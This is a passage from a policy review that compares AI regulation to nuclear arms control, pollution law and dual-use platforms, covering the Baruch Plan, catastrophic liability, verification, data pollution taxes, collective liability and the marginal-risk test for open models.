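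She is right about that, but these uses don't give a regulator a reason to adopt a rule. The word "deterrence" can help people describe a rivalry without showing that deterrence will work. Serious people once wanted an international monopoly on uranium mines, which suggests only that a similar idea for chips is worth considering. In Bartha's terms, such uses can justify investigation, but anyone who wants to copy a nuclear rule still has to show that AI is similar in whatever respect made the rule work. The review also can't show how often the comparison is useful, because Hatz's criteria excluded anyone who studied the nuclear record and drew no advice about AI from it.

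### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Hatz's review covers several works on why the offer failed.

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. Their scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an international authority that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would also do advanced research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. States could still run power stations, using fuel the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons.

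President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June, and opened his speech with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
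|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International ownership | International ownership or management, with more left to private firms | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, once the authority exists | Given up only after controls are in place | Destroyed within three months |
| Cheating | Openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Penalties under national law; the veto stays |

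The main dispute was over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The Americans wanted controls first, because the Soviet Union might otherwise build bombs in secret. The Soviet Union wanted the reverse, since America would otherwise keep its monopoly while the controls were being set up. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because America could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn after giving up very little.

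In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

A better draft might not have prevented the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it "overdetermined" because the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They find that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, while the Soviets wanted propaganda and information about the American bomb.

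The plan also contained technical mistakes. Its framers thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that owning the mines would no longer have worked. Denaturing fuel as the framers imagined turned out to be impossible. Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that Lilienthal later accepted that he and the other experts had been wrong about what atomic energy would become. Chip controls rely on similar forecasts. The controls will weaken if China builds its own supply chain, as it is trying to do, or if developers learn to train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

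An agreement to slow AI would face the same dispute over who goes first. The leading country would want inspections working before it slowed down, and a country that was behind would want the leader to slow down first. A RAND study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The fairness objection applies to Chips for Peace because it depends on an American lead, though sharing benefits might make it more acceptable than Baruch's plan was. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that the failure of Baruch's plan is thin evidence about the prospects for any treaty. The dispute over who goes first is a better guide, because it arises whenever the leading side has to give something up before it can trust the other.

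### Who pays for a nuclear accident

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The activity must generally create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and it must not be in common use. Training frontier AI could meet the first condition if researchers who fear loss of control are right. Meeting the second depends on whether a court counts the companies that train the models or the people who use them.

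The nuclear liability rules proposed for AI come from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that covers power stations. Each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a pool, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The insurance and the pool together set the limit on liability, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond it. In the worst accidents, an operator must pay even if it was careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes similar rules for AI, points out that operators are also liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to pay if criminals stole a model from its poorly guarded computers and used it to cause harm.

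*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts this system to frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. A cap on liability set well above the developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would therefore make more money available to victims than unlimited liability without insurance. Making only the developer liable would reduce litigation and keep premiums down, but a business that used the model recklessly would escape these claims. Trout considers developers better placed than users to prevent the worst accidents, especially as models come to act with less supervision. This is less convincing when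 a user has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

An annual insurance premium would also charge companies for a risk they don't believe in, which matters because the companies that move fastest are probably those that most underestimate the danger. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers have done. The nuclear industry also monitors itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by showing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the regulator.

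The sums are harder to match. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200bn would make developers little more careful, but insurers would cover only about $20bn of that for one company. If ten developers pooled the other $180bn, each would owe $18bn for an accident at one of them, and some could not pay that much. He expects governments to cover losses that nobody can insure. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran also observes that if a company in South-East Asia adapts an American model and the adapted model harms people elsewhere, it is unclear which country's law applies.

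Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes increasing developers' liability. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous and to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so he wants developers to pay for that risk beforehand.

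Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe that nobody could pay for, so the expected harm is $10bn. Suppose it also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $100m accident through the same kind of failure. To make the developer bear the full $10bn in advance, punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $200bn, or 2,000 times the harm done. Few companies could pay that, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 2 chance, the punitive damages would fall to $20bn. Weil's proposal therefore works best when smaller accidents are likely to come before a catastrophe, and poorly when they are not.

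Trout and Weil also differ over whether less AI development would be a loss. Trout objects that a very high cap would reduce frontier development without making it more careful. An official who thinks of AI as a bomb might be content with that result.

### Where AI stops resembling a bomb

The nuclear comparison has become so common that critics now worry about its effect on policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls it ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. She thinks the comparison is useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Some nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch, and the same reasoning would support an outside check on AI releases.

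But she adds that the two decisions do harm in different ways. A missile kills people within half an hour, while a model does harm later, when users choose to misuse it. The nuclear field has no equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. A check on the company's chief executive therefore covers only part of the danger, because the people who misuse the model decide to do so after its release.

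In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so the United States can supply reactors to other countries on the condition that they do not enrich. No such condition is available for AI, because the same system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate the contrast a little, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, although inspectors can measure how far the uranium has been enriched.

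AI is also digital, and mostly built by private companies. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, but anyone can download a published model and cheaply remove its safeguards. In 2023, firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A government that ran its own weapons laboratories could decide what they produced, but to control AI it has to regulate companies that have strong commercial reasons to look for loopholes.

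Because of these differences, some nuclear rules would work less well for AI than others. Models can be copied, which makes them hard to keep secret or recall, but copying does not make chips easier to manufacture. Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a real similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, and that restricting them could limit who builds the most advanced models, but they have doubts about what happens after those models are built. Even experts disagree about how many organisations can build such models.

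Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little to deterrence once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, so it has a reason to accept limits. Nobody has identified a similar threshold for AI, and a better system may always bring a further advantage.

Critics also question the kind of catastrophe the comparison suggests. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, argues that AI is less like nuclear war than like nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in uncertain ways. Its examples include disinformation and political polarisation. Inspectors looking for one dangerous machine would miss those harms, though they might still catch a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

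Klyman and Piliero would restrict behaviour more than technology. America and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed in 1972 on rules for ships that met at sea, including advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would give each government a reason to supervise its own developers. Rules on behaviour last longer than a list of banned chips, but they do nothing about terrorists, who are not parties to treaties.

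### What inspectors learned

Supporters of inspection can accept most of these differences and still learn from people who have carried out inspections. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises many nuclear comparisons but makes an exception for verification. It separates two tasks that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms-control verification checks whether two or more states are keeping an agreement about their weapons. Counting the chips in a company's data centre resembles the IAEA's work. Confirming that China and the United States have both paused a military project is arms control, and would need its own agreement about what each side may inspect.

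The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to discover in time whether a state has diverted at least a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold, perhaps an amount of computing power. That threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all.

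Negotiators can also limit a ban to what they can observe. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow would allow three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. An AI treaty could likewise cover very large training runs, which need buildings and electricity that outsiders can see, and exempt smaller ones. The drawback is that such a treaty would allow dangerous models trained on a small scale, just as the test ban allowed both countries to continue testing underground for decades.

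According to Panda, technology has limited nuclear verification, but politics has been the greater obstacle. Fear of the worst case can make governments demand more certainty than any inspector could provide. Panda recommends doing the technical work before the political opportunity arrives. Hatz describes a study by Mauricio Baker with the compatible conclusion that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, provided that verification focuses on hardware and preparation starts early.

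Governments can do much of this work without a treaty. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government could begin by counting the chips in its country's data centres and checking its developers' claims about their training runs. If inspectors can't do that reliably at home, where they have legal authority, they are unlikely to manage it in a rival's data centres.

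## AI compared with a diffuse pollutant

An official who compares AI to a diffuse pollutant worries about the combined effect of millions of ordinary uses, even if no single model or user is dangerous. One farmer who spreads slightly too much fertiliser does almost no harm to the lake downstream, but a thousand farmers doing the same can kill its fish and ruin the people who live by fishing. A farmer who cut back alone would bear the cost and barely change the lake.

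Some AI harms could, like those of a diffuse pollutant, be hard to notice at any one source but large in total. Suppose many employers use similar software to screen job applicants, and it passes 50% of qualified men and 48% of qualified women. An employer with a hundred qualified female applicants turns away two more than it would at the men's pass rate, and will probably never notice. Across 500,000 such applicants, 10,000 women lose an interview because of this gap.

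| Candidate harm | What builds up | Who bears it | If the source stopped today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded information | Unreliable text online and in journals | Readers, including people who never use AI | The text stays until someone removes it |
| Eroded privacy | Copies of personal data and inferences from them | People in the data, and their relatives and friends | Leaked copies remain |
| Biased decisions | Lost jobs, loans and places | The people refused | New refusals stop, but careers may not recover |
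| Dependence on AI | Lost skills | Users, and whoever relies on their skills | Skills return only if people relearn them |

The property in the last column affects how early a regulator has to act. A bank can replace a biased model overnight, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record, which is like plastic in the sea in that respect. Dependence on AI fits the comparison least well because it mainly harms the person who chose to use AI. It becomes an externality when other people need the skill that the user has lost. For example, *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem* argues that overreliance on AI could weaken society's ability to solve environmental problems.

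### Ben-Shahar's data pollution

The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar developed a detailed version of the comparison before ChatGPT existed. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) argues that privacy law concentrates on protecting the person who hands over data, when much of the harm falls on others. When Google scanned its users' email, it also read messages from people who had never signed up. A genetic test reveals facts about the customer's relatives. The fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised, and clusters of activity in empty places revealed the locations of American military bases.

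Consent is a poor remedy for harm to third parties, because two people making a contract have little reason to protect a third. Chatbots raise the same problem whenever someone pastes in a friend's medical letter and asks what it means.

Ben-Shahar also uses the idea to explain why people tell pollsters they value their data and then give it away for very little. He thinks they fear what databases do to society and care much less about their own exposure. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it. People may simply not understand what they are giving away, which is one of his reasons for thinking that contracts fail.

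Ben-Shahar's leading example, Cambridge Analytica, is also his least certain. The political consultancy obtained Facebook data that may have helped spread false advertisements before the 2016 American election. Ben-Shahar counts this as harm to the whole electoral system, but he doesn't say how many votes it changed, and he asks what cost anyone could attach to a distorted election. Most of the harms in the table are similarly hard to quantify.

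### Plastics and late regulation

Baxter's essay in Just Security is mainly about timing. Plastic became so useful that governments now struggle to restrict it. The 2024 US strategy on plastic pollution is not binding, and most limits on plastic bags are state or local. She doubts that consumers will restrain AI either, since almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using it.

She proposes rules that vary with the riskiness of the use, as in the EU's AI Act, and public education about AI, for instance in libraries. Neither comes from pollution law. The plastics comparison supports acting quickly but doesn't show which rules to adopt. Acting early is also hard, because a regulator in 1910 could hardly have guessed that plastic bags and bottles would cause more trouble than billiard balls, one of the first uses of plastic. A narrow rule can still help after a product has spread.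 In 2015 Congress banned plastic microbeads from products such as face scrubs, with little loss to consumers.

### From small harms to collapse

Accumulating harms might also end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive path, where a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects, from an accumulative one, where many lesser harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares the accumulative path to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

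She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have taken over household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news riot, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate as regional conflicts grow into wars.

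The scenario is good evidence that earlier harms would worsen such an attack, but weaker evidence that gradual harm is the main danger, because blackouts across three continents would be a disaster in any society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as evidence. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it.

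Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development to deal with decisive risks, and a network of sector regulators to watch for accumulating ones. The regulators would share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She answers the possible objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms by arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

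### Taxes and caps

Ben-Shahar would tax personal data when a company collects it. The rate would be higher for sensitive data and lower where the collector has good reason to want it, so a hospital would pay less for health data than a gym. He would rather charge users than companies, because users expose other people. Someone with 1,000 Facebook friends would pay more than someone with 100. He accepts that it may be impossible to estimate the social cost of data even roughly, and suggests starting with a small tax that would at least discourage companies from hoarding data they don't need.

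Proposals to tax AI tend to choose something easy to count. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, favours taxing carbon because it is one of AI's easiest externalities to measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on model use to offset economic damage such as lost tax revenue. Use would be counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The newsletter *Taxing the Slop* proposes taxing the volume of AI output, so that officials need not separate good output from bad.

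The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that officials could even identify a token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). That seems too pessimistic, since AI companies already bill many customers by the token. A bigger problem with a tax on tokens is that they do not measure harm. A fabricated clinical trial report would incur the same tax as an honest one of the same length.

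In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) think privacy loss and discrimination may not be suitable for taxation at all, because they violate people's rights. A tax on discrimination would imply that a company is allowed to discriminate if it pays. But Faivre and Cen also want taxes to fund oversight, and even a poorly targeted tax could pay for people to measure the harm.

The alternative is a cap, which Weitzman's result favours if each further unit does much more harm than the last. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to run their models. In the simplest scheme they describe, a company's allowance is

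*A* = *γH*

where *H* is its past use and *γ* is a fraction below one. If *γ* is 0.9, a company that used 100 units receives 90 and must become more efficient or buy allowances from a competitor. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller firms compete, and their unit suits those aims. It would not suit a cap on false information, because a more efficient company could produce more of it with the same allowance.

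Ben-Shahar doubts that trading would work for data. The American market in sulphur dioxide allowances covered one gas from a known group of power plants, whereas almost any business can collect data. The harm also comes from combining data. If one company is allowed to hold addresses and another is allowed to hold medical histories, a trade between them could create the database the cap was meant to prevent. Trading makes more sense for junk research, since a fabricated paper does about the same damage whichever model wrote it. The cap could limit the number of fabricated papers in each field per year, if auditors could detect them reliably.

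### Impact assessments and inventories

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The law lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has described the harm. An AI developer could likewise study a model's effects before releasing it and report each effect in its own unit. It might give the share of medical answers that are wrong, the gap in approval rates between men and women in percentage points, and the number of people whose personal details the model can reproduce.

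Ben-Shahar considers such statements as part of a permit system for sensitive data. He fears that officials would either refuse too many permits, because nobody notices the benefits of a project that never happened, or only check consent forms. Diffuse harm creates a further problem, because a study of a single employer's screening software would find only two lost interviews, and the effect would seem negligible. The assessment has to cover everyone who uses the software, and only its developer is likely to know who they are.

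A public emissions inventory records what each source releases. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, and the government publishes the figures. Factories may use reasonable estimates where they have no measurements.

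Large AI developers could publish annual figures too, such as how many images their models generated, what share carried a watermark, how many accounts they closed for fraud and how many personal records they leaked. These figures measure different things and can't sensibly be added up, but they would still show whether a company's leaks were rising and which of its competitors had fewer.

### Charging everyone for the total

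Farm runoff is hard to regulate because an official can measure the pollution in a stream but often cannot tell which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposed basing every farm's payment on the total. If *x* is the measured pollution and *x̄* is the target, polluter *i* pays

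*Tᵢ* = *tᵢ*(*x* − *x̄*) + *kᵢ* when pollution is above the target

*Tᵢ* = *tᵢ*(*x* − *x̄*) when it is at or below the target

Here *tᵢ* is a rate per unit of pollution and *kᵢ* is a fixed penalty for missing the target. When pollution is below the target, the payment is negative, so the polluter receives money.

Suppose ten AI developers share a target of 5,000 fabricated research papers a year, and each paper does $1,000 of harm (the figures are invented). Every developer must pay $1,000 for each paper above the target, with no fixed penalty. Auditors check a random sample of papers and estimate that there were 6,000 fabricated ones, so each developer pays $1m. A developer whose new filter stops 100 papers saves $100,000, which equals the harm it prevents. If the ten had split the bill for the harm instead, the same filter would have saved the developer only $10,000, and it would have been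 tempted to leave the work to the others.

This incentive requires the developers to pay a combined $10m for $1m of excess harm. If the total fell to 4,000, the government would owe them $10m for a $1m improvement. A fixed penalty on its own avoids those payouts, but the regulator must know how much each developer can influence the result. If a $1m filter reduces the chance of missing the target by two percentage points, the penalty must be at least $50m for the filter to be worth buying. Segerson's preferred compromise combines a low rate with a fixed penalty.

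The scheme suits AI in some ways. Officials would not have to read anyone's conversations, and each developer could choose the cheapest way to reduce the harm. But a developer might have to pay for papers that people fabricated without AI, or with a downloaded model that no company controls, just as a farmer may have to pay because of bad weather.

The regulator also has to know who the polluters are. A stream drains a definite area, which limits who could have polluted it, but an article on the internet could come from anywhere. Segerson's charge would therefore work best where the possible sources are known, such as in a health service that buys record-keeping software from four suppliers and keeps finding errors in its shared records.

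### When nobody can say who did it

Someone who sues over pollution must usually show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If ten companies are equally likely to have leaked the data used to steal someone's identity, the probability for each is only 10%, so the victim loses against all ten even though one of them leaked it. Ben-Shahar points out that strict liability does not help, because the victim must still prove causation. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, similarly worried that discrimination and information pollution spread in ways that make responsibility very hard to attribute.

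Suppose a health service spends $10m on a useless drug because AI-written trials have contaminated the research. Three companies, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, have models that produce such papers, and nobody can tell whose model wrote these. The law has some older ways to handle such cases.

LPE Project's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* notes that courts treated pollution as a nuisance long before economists wrote about externalities. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. Governments bring most public nuisance cases, because a private person can sue only if they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. A state could ask a court to make the three companies pay for finding and retracting the false papers, but it would have to establish that the public has a right to reliable research, as it has to clean water. American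 courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making three other companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 to deal with contaminated land. It can make the site's owner, or any company that sent waste there, pay for the entire clean-up if the harm cannot be divided. Whoever pays can then sue the others for their shares. Under a similar rule for AI, the health service could recover all $10m from any of the three developers, or perhaps from the journal's publisher as the equivalent of the site's owner. The victim would be paid even if one company were bankrupt. However, the company with 10% of the market might have to pay the full amount before recovering anything from the others,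 and Ball's objection that plaintiffs pursue the richest defendant would still apply. Clean-up also has limits. Journals can retract papers, but Ben-Shahar notes that nobody can clean up leaked data.

Market-share liability divides the damages among companies at the start. It comes from a 1980 California case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could not find out which manufacturer had made the pills decades earlier, so the court made each defendant liable in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made those pills. Under this rule, the three AI companies would pay $6m, $3m and $1m. The rule was reasonable for DES because the manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, but AI models differ, and the company with the most customers may have the best safeguards. A company with 30%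 of the market that prevented $1m of harm would also save only $300,000, compared with $1m under Segerson's charge.

Ben-Shahar would bypass private lawsuits and have the government fine companies a preset amount for each person whose data they expose. He uses American figures for the average loss per victim of identity theft ($1,500) and the chance that someone whose social security number leaks becomes a victim (14–30%). The fine would then be $210 to $450 a person. The credit agency Equifax would have owed between $30bn and $64bn for its 2017 breach, which exposed 143 million people. But Ben-Shahar also cites an estimate that all identity fraud in the United States costs $16.8bn a year. The fine looks too high, probably because many victims' data had also leaked elsewhere and some would have suffered fraud anyway. He says total fines should equal total harm, so a regulator would have to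 reduce the rate, and would need good records of other leaks to know by how much.

### Useful output, free speech and sudden disasters

A steelworks can filter its smoke and sell the same steel. The harms of AI output are harder to separate from its benefits, because the same paragraph about a drug can help one reader and mislead another. Ben-Shahar argues that a tax on data can largely ignore the benefits of data, since companies already have a reason to turn them into profit. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a company that answers millions of questions for free probably captures only part of the value of its answers. If the benefits it cannot charge for exceed the harms it does not pay for, the reasoning behind a pollution tax supports a subsidy.

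Free-speech law adds another obstacle, at least in the United States. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because it singled out the press. A tax on tokens might face a similar challenge. It is less clear how far the Constitution protects text that no person wrote, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A tax on all output would still be easier to defend in court than one on false or harmful statements, which would require officials to judge what is true, but it would track the harm less closely.

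A pollution charge can also fail to reflect the harm from a single catastrophe. At $1 per million tokens, the tax on a 10,000-token conversation that helps a terrorist with a pathogen would be one cent. An annual average of false answers or biased decisions would not reveal the danger either. But environmental law also covers sudden accidents. The 1986 law that created the Toxics Release Inventory required communities to plan for chemical accidents like the one at Bhopal. An AI regulator could likewise publish inventories of gradual harms and test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

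### Counting before there is a common unit

The lack of an agreed unit is a serious objection to a tax or a cap, but a weaker one to an inventory. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, yet the first toxic-release reports measured releases only in pounds. Because those reports existed, the Environmental Protection Agency could later build a model that weighted releases by toxicity and by how many people they might reach.

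It is less certain whether publication itself reduced pollution. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in a little over a decade, but partly because factories changed how they estimated them. Ben-Shahar, who thinks disclosure rarely changes consumers' behaviour, cites researchers who consider the inventory's effect on pollution overstated. He accepts that the inventory may help public authorities respond to spills.

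Public databases of AI incidents are a start, but they rely heavily on press reports, so they are better at recording a chatbot's dangerous advice to one person than a two-point gap in interview rates. Journalists are unlikely to report that one employer wrongly turned away two women. To count all 10,000 women affected, someone would have to collect the same figures from every employer that uses the software. Regulators could require those figures before anyone agrees on how to value a lost interview.

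## AI compared with a dual-use platform

Most people who use a general-purpose AI model do something harmless, such as drafting a letter or fixing a spreadsheet, but a few use it to defraud someone. An official who compares the model to the telephone network wants to punish the fraudsters and keep the model available.

Comparing AI with a dual-use platform fits the way companies build it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", describes such a model as an "intermediary" asset that other people adapt for their own purposes. For example, a hospital and a fraud gang may use letter-writing tools that run on the same model. Because people can adapt a foundation model in so many ways, its effects on society are harder to predict than those of a system built for one job.

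### Rules for uses

If harm depends on use, it makes sense to regulate each use separately, as governments did with electricity. The Spectator Australia draws that parallel and also opposes special favours for new technology. It warns against repeating with AI the mistake made with Uber, which escaped many taxi rules by presenting itself as a technology company. A lender that uses AI should obey the same lending law as any other lender.

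Several parties usually share control over how an AI model is used. Suppose a clinic buys a note-writing tool from a software company, which built it on another firm's model. The model's developer can measure how often the model invents facts, the software company can test it on medical notes, and the doctor can check each note before signing it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns against making the developer responsible for all of these checks, since the developer cannot know every setting in which people will use its model.

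Rules on how a technology is used work best when people can trace the harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, it is clear whose software was driving. The car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act.

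### The marginal-risk test

A model can help a criminal without adding much to what the criminal could already do. Suppose fraudsters would carry out 1,000 frauds a year with existing tools and 1,050 once a new model is available. The model's marginal risk is 50 frauds a year, even if the fraudsters use it in 400 of the 1,050.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test for open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the idea comes from an earlier policy brief. The test has six steps:

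1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The comparison can be with older technology or with closed models, which a company runs on its own computers. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, because users often get around their safeguards. They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some steps incomplete. Those six studies had therefore not shown an increase in risk, though this does not mean the models are safe.

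Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. In the first, people use open models to make sexual images of someone without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, but an open model can be adapted to depict a particular person, and then almost anyone can use it. Some of these models run on a phone, and users can easily remove the safeguards. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought it was too late to withdraw the general models, and recommended acting against specially adapted versions and the websites that spread the images.

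The second case was software that finds security flaws. Attackers already had good automated tools, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The marginal risk therefore looked low in early 2024. That judgement assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that this justified urgent action. The test is still useful, but its results can go out of date quickly.

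Kapoor and colleagues say that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. The test's baseline also shifts as new models come out. If each of ten successive models increases successful attacks by 10% over the one before, every release looks fairly harmless, but attacks rise to about 2.6 times their original level. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing the level of attacks under each new model with the level at a fixed date.

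### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the most developed argument for treating AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. A technology can be normal in their sense and still transform industry, as electricity did. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, though for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be similarly gradual, and they expect people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

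Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, that slow adoption offers no protection from criminals, who don't have to reorganise a business before using AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on where defences work best. A fraudster may ask a model to read public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. To guard against bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

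They call this approach resilience. It includes preparing hospitals and power grids for disasters of any kind, paying people to report software flaws, and giving defenders good AI tools. They prefer it to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or chip controls. They argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly, and that restrictions burden toolmakers and honest users instead of the people who do harm. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later made online banking possible.

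A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could help in this way. They also accept that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens their case somewhat, because an official may have to choose between a restriction she can impose now and an unfunded defence programme.

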